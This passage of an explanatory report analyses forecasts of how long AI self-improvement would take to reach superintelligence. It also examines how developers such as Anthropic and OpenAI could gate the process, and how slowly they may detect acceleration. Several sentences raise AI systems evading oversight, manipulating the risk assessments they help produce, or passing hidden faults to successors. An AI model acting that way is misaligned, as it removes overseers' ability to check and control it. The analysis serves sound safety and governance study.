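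Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics and speed up computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly. They acknowledge that separating the two kinds of capability so cleanly is a strong simplification, because skill at optimising algorithms overlaps with much of mathematics and programming.

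### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), present the fullest sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though both transformed society, and they object to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They reject fast takeoff, but they describe their essay as stating a worldview and don't try to answer every counterargument.

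They also object to the word "superintelligence", which they call a slippery concept, and replace it with capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system can be extremely capable and still have little power if people control what it may do. They expect people and organisations to keep most of that control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. If they are right, a system could pass every test of superintelligence without making human labour unnecessary.

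Their argument about speed concerns the steps between a new method and its effects. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of methods, such as language models, from the creation of products, such as AI code editors, and from their adoption. He argues that slow adoption also limits innovation, because AI systems such as self-driving cars now have to learn by doing. An article from the publisher O'Reilly quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to these patterns. As evidence of slow adoption, he cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that 7 percent of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1 percent of its free users had been using models that reason at length on a given day.

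Those figures show how slowly the public changes its habits, but they are weak evidence about AI research. An AI company can use a new model on its own code as soon as it is ready, and Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude for most of their coding in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for broad capabilities, because a system that has to learn from real patients, customers or roads can't do so until people give it access to them.

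Cunningham and colleagues give the main reply to this kind of scepticism. A system built only to improve algorithms might discover a more general way of learning, perhaps one that needs very few examples and lets a model keep learning while people use it. Progress on that narrow task could then quickly lead to progress on many others. Such learning is possible, since most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours. AI systems could also pool their experience, so a million copies that each spent one hour with customers would gain a million hours of practice.

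But even if such a method is possible, the loop might not find it soon. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI agents will be worse at major breakthroughs than at raising benchmark scores. Even a perfect learner would sometimes have to wait for data. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, nobody can learn about them from a five-week trial, though better theories might reduce the number of trials needed.

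### Where the loop could stop

The loop could also stop before it reaches superintelligence. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unfair game and can't predict some chaotic systems.
- Physical resources: the solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy.
- Hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
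- Algorithms: the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design running on the same chips.
- Training data: some knowledge depends on context or is hard to put into words, so developers may be unable to collect enough of it.
- The starting system: the first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stop the process early.

The limits on intelligence itself and on physical resources probably have little effect on the gap, because people are far from reaching either. The other four limits could stop the loop much sooner. Ord adds that two intelligence explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels.

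A ceiling far above superintelligence would barely affect the timing. In the simplest model, exponential growth slows as A approaches a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

With a tenfold initial speed-up, a thousandfold gain takes 7.5 months if there is no ceiling, 8.3 months if the ceiling is 2,000 times the starting level, and about 10 months if it is 1,100 times. If the ceiling is 900 times, a thousandfold gain is impossible. Progress in the early months would look almost the same in all four cases, so a fast start is weak evidence that recursive self-improvement will reach superintelligence.

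In power-law models such as Jones's, progress never stops completely, because research only gets gradually harder. Ord points out that this follows from the equation the models use. In reality, a system might run out of room for improvement, or become so large and complicated that each change causes as many problems as it solves.

Most of these ceilings are not permanent. Better chips, new data or a new kind of algorithm could restart the loop, but they might take years to arrive. In the same example, AI might make algorithms a hundred times more efficient in five months and then stall on a problem that none of its copies can solve. If the solution took another three years, the gap would last more than three years despite the fast start.

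## Forecasts of the length of the gap

Published forecasts of the gap range from under a year to almost two decades. Some of the spread exists because forecasters measure the gap from different starting points and make different assumptions about chips and human restraint.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027* starts from automated coding. Eight months later, they and their colleagues replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which starts from a slightly easier standard of automated coding. Lifland also gave his personal estimate in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Davidson and Houlden's paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from the point when AI does all AI research. It has no end point and instead estimates how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year.

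*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts the interval closest to the gap as defined here. The interval runs from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields, though a different system may surpass them in each field. The longest forecasts come from *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) and from Kurzweil, who since 1999 has predicted human-level AI for 2029 and who dates the singularity to 2045.

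| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Compute held fixed? | Deliberate slowing assumed away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Davidson, 2023) | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | No | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025) | Automated coding | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | Yes, for training | Yes, in effect |
| Forethought (August 2025) | Automated AI research | None | About 60 percent chance that 3 years of progress fit into 1, about 20 percent for 10 years | Yes | Yes |
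| AI Futures Project (December 2025), Lifland's own view | Automated coding | Superintelligence | 30 percent chance of under 1 year, 60 percent of under 3 | No | Unclear |
| AXRP (August 2026), Lifland | Automated coding | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 20 percent chance of over 10 | No | Unclear |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI that can do most knowledge work | AI smarter than top geniuses in most fields | Median 4 years, 25 percent chance of under 1, 25 percent of over 10 | No | No |
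| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Automated AI development, 2028–2032 | Superintelligence, 2044–2050 | At most 16 to 18 years | No | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI, 2029 | Singularity, 2045 | 16 years | No | No |

Two entries are unclear because the forecasters had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowing. In a later update, the AI Futures Project admitted that some of them had assumed no such slowing, although its documentation implied the opposite. Its forecasts now describe what would happen if AI progress went as fast as technically feasible.

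Subtracting one median forecast date from another can overstate the gap between them. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median date was 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI that at least matches top experts at practically every cognitive task, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. When two waits each have some chance of being very long, the median of the total is usually greater than the sum of the medians. His median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, so he probably expects the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year.

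Many well-known predictions concern only when AI research will be fully automated. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), for example, Kokotajlo's median is the end of 2028. Someone could accept that date and still expect a gap of ten years. The gap could also be long because governments choose to delay superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. AI stays at the level of top experts from the mid-2030s, so most of the gap in that scenario is due to the delay.

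### Years of progress in one year

Davidson estimated that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year if nobody deliberately slowed down, but he never claimed that his 2023 model described the period after full automation well. The model, described by Open Philanthropy, assumes that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and improving existing methods, without a new paradigm. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

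The 2025 paper with Houlden models that later period. It begins when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while the number of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges, many times over:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
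| Return to research, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in pace from doubling research labour | 11 percent | 23 percent | 52 percent |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the third row allows for software to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. As software approaches the limit, the return to research falls steadily to zero.

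Forethought estimates the initial speed-up using several rough methods. Five AI researchers' direct estimates imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress, but their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up imply a 28-fold one. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, eightfold, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

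The paper starts its estimate of the return to research from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition. It then makes adjustments similar to Eth and Davidson's, raising the figure to 4 to account for gains in capability and improvements made after pretraining, and lowering it to 1.7 because compute is fixed. It lowers the figure again, to 1.2, because research gets harder before full automation.

The least certain input is how much training efficiency can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. Matching the brain would then improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude, give or take two. They allow another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for surpassing it, since a brain sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and cannot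 copy what another brain has learned. Epoch AI has documented a gain of about two orders of magnitude over three years for GPT-2, but has not documented a much larger gain over any period.

The headline results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress. If research kept its initial pace, fitting that into one year would take a sixfold speed-up. Their range of initial speed-ups implies a 60 percent chance of at least that much. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year would take a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17 percent chance. The full simulation gives almost the same chances, 57 and 18 percent, because the cases where research later accelerates roughly cancel those where it slows down.

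Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41 percent chance that three years of progress fit into four months, compared with 21 percent if research kept its initial pace. It gives a 12 percent chance that ten years of progress fit into four months, which would be impossible at a constant pace because it requires a 60-fold speed-up.

These figures give the length of the gap only indirectly. At recent rates, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and a millionfold in six. If superintelligence takes a millionfold gain, as Greenblatt's conversion roughly suggests, the chance of reaching it within a year of full automation is between 20 and 60 percent. Continued growth in compute would raise that chance.

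The formal method could make these probabilities look better founded than they are. Drawing guesses at random thousands of times shows what the guesses imply, but adds no evidence that they are right. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warns of "garbage in, garbage out", and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The model also leaves out sudden paradigm shifts and the possibility that existing methods stop working soon after full automation.

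Two variants test the structure of the model. Adding time to retrain each new system hardly changes the results, because retraining slows deceleration as well as acceleration. Letting AI speed up research gradually over five years raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 percent. But that variant also assumes higher returns to research and more room for improvement, so the increase does not show that a gradual start is faster.

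### More than a century of research in about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would need for each step without AI's help or more training compute. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work, with the speed-up increasing during each step.

| Step | Median time for people alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to AI that matches the best human AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of no wait | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
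| To AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The forecast estimates that work that would take people alone about 118 years will be done in roughly one year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

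The figure of 19 years is sensitive to the guesses behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that getting to an AI as good as a company's median researcher takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that getting from there to the best researcher takes five more. Those five years multiply the total research done by 1.5, from ten years to 15. The next step covers twice the distance, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, to about 34 years, which takes 19 more. If the second guess had been ten years instead of five, the same calculation would have given 60 years instead of 19.

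The speed-ups are just as uncertain. For AI that matches the best human researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses about separate benefits, such as better-chosen experiments and fewer bugs. This gave a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Those methods used informal polls, answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and what appears to be the same five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden used. Agreement between the two pairs' forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than if they had separate sources.

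A few forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave longer medians of about seven months for the first step and a year for the second. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Why the newer model is slower

The *AI Futures Model* focuses on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, compute for experiments is the bottleneck, so faster progress depends on getting more out of each experiment.

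Research taste can sustain an acceleration by itself if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the new model's median inputs, it improves slightly too slowly. Each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20 percent longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 26 months in the new model and just over three months in the *AI 2027* model.

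Most of the difference comes from how quickly AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves. The AI Futures Project re-estimated this rate from how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. That is better than a guess, but research taste may improve more slowly than skill at tasks with clear answers. The uncertainty is also wide, since taste alone makes each doubling shorter than the last in 38 percent of the simulations.

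The new model also includes growth in the developer's compute, which makes very long gaps less likely because more chips can still enable AI to reach superintelligence if self-improvement stalls. The model gives a 38 percent chance that the transition from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. Forethought's comparable figure, from a rough calculation, is about 20 percent.

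Lifland then uses his judgement to raise the model's probability of reaching superintelligence within a year of automated coding from 26 to 30 percent, and within three years from 43 to 60 percent. He does this mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He also expects developers with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

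In the model, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the same inputs speed up both. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because if automation comes late, developers will have far more chips, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

During 2026, forecasts of when the loop would start changed more than forecasts of its speed. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The task lengths METR measures had been doubling faster than the two had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to lower the task length he thought automated coding required. Their medians for expert-level AI also became about a year and a half earlier. The update changed Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs only slightly, which made the takeoff he forecast slightly faster.

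The AI Futures Project later updated its forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI model before software improvements take effect, which reduced the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspected that the forecasting model lacked other such delays. He gave a 25 percent chance that some unknown bottleneck would keep the time from automated coding to expert-level AI above six months. To allow for automated chip research, he also capped many of the longest simulations at two, five or ten years.

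These models can be very sensitive to a single input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the date of automated coding can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one uncertain assumption, whether METR's task lengths grow faster than exponentially. The later update partly addresses this by adding two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about when the loop starts, but they do not test what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

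The blogger titotal criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027* and questioned the value of such modelling. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says he accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but still thinks the modelling is useful. One benefit is that critics can point to the input they think is wrong. In this case, most of the change in takeoff speed came from a closer look at one part of the model, the growth of research taste.

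### How the gap could last more than a decade

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* accepts that AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors, probably between 2028 and 2032. But it argues that these systems will learn slowly. Although a language model can reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person, it acquires a deep new skill only when its developer trains the next model, which takes weeks to months. Removing people from this process would not make it much faster, because most of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training run.

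More chips would help, but the post predicts that growth in compute will slow after 2028 and again around 2032, as manufacturers run short of chip-making machines and skilled labour. It also argues that most algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, so the early AGIs would have no great advantage over people in inventing a faster way to learn.

In this scenario, robots eventually break the deadlock. AGIs make robots widely useful by 2030–2034, and converting factories to build them takes another three to five years. By 2034–2039, the robots' own industry can support as much chip production as human industry does. If that industry then doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. By 2044–2050, AI systems can train successors so quickly that they get through centuries' worth of research, including whatever discovery superintelligence requires.

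The post presents this as an upper limit on the wait and gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032. The missing discovery could come at any time, and the chips needed to use it already exist. The argument is useful because it describes a way to reach superintelligence even if early AGIs are poor inventors.

The post's argument is less convincing as a reason to expect a long wait. A developer can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs, and AI researchers can choose and check experiments while they wait for a run to finish. Commenters also objected that chips will keep improving and that investors will build robot factories before AGI makes robots profitable. However, a thousand times as many chips will not shorten a training run a thousandfold unless the developer can divide the work among them almost perfectly, so the last stage could take longer than the post allows.

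Kurzweil's forecast of 16 years is instead based on the growth of computing power, which he expected to continue smoothly. He predicted human-level AI by extrapolating that growth and comparing computing power with the brain's. His 16 years end at the singularity, when machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. That is a much higher standard than the first superintelligence, so on his dates the first system far better than the best humans could arrive well before 2045.

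### What one experiment is worth

Different starting points explain little of the disagreement. On Lifland's figures, starting from expert-level AI instead of automated coding shortens the interval by about a year, while the forecasts differ by more than a decade. The most important assumption is how much more progress AI researchers can make with a limited supply of chips, which depends largely on how much they learn from each experiment.

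In the *AI 2027* forecast, 118 years of human research take about one year only because the speed-up climbs from 5 to 2,000. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the same research would take almost five years. At 8, Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, the research would take about 15 years, close to the longest forecasts in the table. This comparison is rough because Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the speed-up against what people could do at the same stage, while Forethought measures it against the recent pace of progress.

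*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* assumes the opposite extreme, that AI researchers are hardly better than people at finding new methods until they have far more chips. The change between the two AI Futures models also comes mostly from what they assume about this ability, which they model as how fast research taste improves.

Lifland says almost nobody has studied how fast AI's research taste improves, at least publicly. Early results from P-Zero Research, cited in the later AI Futures Project update, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of this work, Lifland raised his estimate of that rate by about a tenth. The results are some evidence for a shorter gap, but choosing well among experiments with known outcomes may be easier than deciding what to study next. Testing one model also measures only AI's current research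 taste, while the forecasts depend on how much it improves with each new generation.

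## How a developer could gate self-improvement

Many of these forecasts assume that nobody slows the loop on purpose. A developer that wanted to slow it could use a gate, which stops the next round until a stated condition is met. Anyone designing a gate has to settle four things:

- what to measure
- what level triggers the gate
- what then stops
- who may restart it, and on what evidence

Anthropic adopted a simple gate in November 2026, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Any advance triggers the gate, which blocks only this one use of the new model. As worded, the rule expires after 14 days whatever the company has learned by then, so nobody has to approve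 using the model in that research.

Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so the agency would decide when the wait ends. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials trustworthy.

### Four places to put a gate

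| What the gate restricts | What slows down or stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Gains that need a new model | Research with the existing model |
| Unsupervised research by AI | Any step that no person has checked | Research at the speed people can check it |
| Compute for AI researchers | The number of AI researchers and experiments | Research at a slower pace |
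| Release | Use by customers | The whole loop inside the company |

A gate on release protects the public from misuse, but it does not slow self-improvement, because a developer can use a model for research without selling it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and withholds it from customers until September. If each round of self-improvement takes a month, the developer's AI researchers can complete six rounds before release. They might work faster, since chips that would have served customers are free for research. But lost revenue would eventually limit how many new chips the developer could buy.

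Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that companies will automate AI research almost entirely out of public view, but some company rules still concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use.

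A gate on training acts directly on the self-improvement loop, but algorithms can keep improving during a pause. If they become three times as efficient each year, they become about 1.3 times as efficient during a three-month pause. If progress is ten times as fast, they become almost 16 times as efficient, and the developer gets the whole gain at once when it trains the next model. The rule also has to define training to include fine-tuning, or a developer could keep improving the old model that way.

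Compute is easier to measure than capability, because a developer can count the chips it assigns to AI researchers and to their experiments. If λ is 0.5, cutting both allocations to a quarter halves the pace of research. But as efficiency rises, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so the developer would have to keep reducing the allocation to hold their number constant.

Requiring supervision is closest to what Anthropic says it intends. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering changing its safety policy to preserve human control. Meaningful oversight is hard to define. Claude already produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can comfortably review it, and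 a person who approves a thousand changes a day provides little real oversight.

### How much time a review adds

If superintelligence is six rounds of self-improvement away from AGI and each round takes a month, the gap is six months. Adding a three-month review before each round extends the gap to 24 months, 18 of which are review.

A review of fixed length slows progress proportionally more when the rounds are short. In the earlier example where rounds shrink from 13 weeks to two, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds and 37 weeks. A 13-week review before each round would extend this to 167 weeks, more than three years.

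Both calculations assume that research stops during the review. Under Anthropic's rule and the law Amodei proposes, research would continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Six 60-day waits that stopped all research would add almost a year.

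The delay is short because the previous model is only slightly worse. If it does research at 80 percent of the new model's pace, a 60-day wait sets research back by 12 days. If it works at half the new model's pace, the wait sets research back by 30 days. To get the full 18 months of delay in the six-round example, a developer would have to stop the old model's capability research too.

Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. Their figures are only as reliable as the takeoff model, but the reason for the short delay does not depend on the model's details. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day wait. If the decisive stage takes six more generations of Claude, as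 he supposes, the waits total 84 days even if all research stops. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports his argument that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

A wait after each model also gives a developer a reason to train fewer, much stronger models. With 90-day waits, a thousandfold gain would involve 900 days of waiting if made in ten doublings, but only 270 if made in three tenfold jumps. Reviewers would then have to assess a less familiar system each time. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems.

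He lists other possible restrictions, including bans on certain approaches to self-improvement, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. A monthly limit would remove the advantage of large jumps. If algorithmic efficiency could rise by at most 10 percent a month, it could at most roughly triple each year, and a thousandfold gain would take at least six years however many models the developer trained. Such a limit needs a measure that the developer can't easily manipulate, whereas a waiting period can be checked by counting days. If developers reported their generation times, regulators would at least know how often a wait would apply.

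### What Anthropic's policy requires

In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company sets a threshold for automated AI research. Either of two conditions meets it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that progress will speed up further.

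The second condition concerns the pace of progress, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which requires software progress to be three times as fast.

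The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared progress only with what it would be without AI. Suppose ideas became so much harder to find that progress without AI would fall by half, and AI restored the old pace. This could have met the April threshold but does not meet the July one, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and does not consider a constant pace a sign of it. The July threshold fits that aim better, but it is also harder to meet, and AI could do much of the research without meeting it.

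Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, pursue ambitious security research and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also planned to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal in October for its safeguards against biological weapons.

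Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that neither a hostile state nor the developer's chief executive could use them to cause one. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

Earlier versions of the policy contained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay development of models past the threshold in only two situations:

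- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

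Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to it. It says it made the change because if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development may continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. External reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a model.

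### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and safety cases

OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The April 2025 version sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

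OpenAI requires strong security at the High capability level. At the Critical level, it would halt further development, including training, until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

Google DeepMind also has two levels in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The first applies once AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past. The second applies once AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At each level, the company recommends tighter security and reviews the safety of large-scale internal use as well as releases.

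Internal bodies control the restart at both companies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the leadership and a board committee, while councils within Google DeepMind and Google approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold.

A safety case would give these bodies a clearer condition for restarting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer has to show why it may continue, so work stays paused if evidence is missing, whereas under a capability threshold it could usually go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) allows for using safety cases in decisions about internal deployment too, so a developer could require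 one before using a new model in its own research.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

One of OpenAI's two conditions is that progress continues at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI's models would make what was 15 months' worth of progress in 2024 terms before they met the condition, which shows one danger of waiting for proof. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger the gate sooner, but only if OpenAI recognised that it had one.

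Measurements of pace are also too imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so whether a developer with that result should stop depends on how the rule is worded. A rule to stop only when the developer is confident the pace has doubled would let it continue, while a rule to stop when it can't rule out a doubling would already have required it to stop.

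Noise is less of a problem when progress is very fast. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a developer needs to see a rise 4 points larger than usual to be sure that progress has sped up. If the pace doubles, the developer can be sure after 3.2 months, by which time the models have gained 8 points. If the pace rises tenfold, it can be sure after 11 days, when they have gained only 4.4 points.

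But this works only if the developer tests its models almost continuously and someone acts on the results immediately. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at ten times the normal pace, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but a one-month round of self-improvement would be over by that deadline.

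A developer could schedule tests by progress instead of by date. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the policy, describes a rule that OpenAI test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, the rule requires a test about every four months. If the doublings came ten times as often, it would require one every 11 or 12 days.

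Good tests may take longer than a one-month round of self-improvement. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would have spanned about two and a half one-month rounds. Scheduling tests by progress therefore protects people only if the developer waits for each test to finish before starting the next round.

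Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can be slow to notice an acceleration. UA.News reports that the company told investors it had not always identified significant accelerations immediately and might miss future ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

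Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, almost four months after the date METR examined. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. A trigger based on expected models can give earlier warning than one based on finished models, but it relies on the developer to forecast honestly even though the forecast may oblige it to slow down.

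A developer can also allow for late detection by acting well before the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming hard to rule out an earlier version of its AI research threshold with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Writing a report is a small burden if the alarm is false, but stopping research early would be a much larger one, so a developer might reasonably use a low trigger for extra tests and a higher one for a halt.

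Another reason to act early is that the evidence may become less trustworthy later. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems past the threshold might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results. The developer would then need people, or older systems it had better reason to trust, to check the evidence before it opened the gate.

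## Whether a developer would keep a gate under competition

A developer that waits at its own gate loses time to any rival without one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included people who would help run such gates, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

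### Reasons to wait

A model with a hidden fault may pass it on when it helps to build its successor. Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of picking up a serious fault that all later generations inherit. After six generations, the chance of at least one such fault is about 26 percent. If a review before each new round catches four faults in five, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If it catches only one in five, the chance is still about 22 percent, so the developer gains little by waiting for the review.

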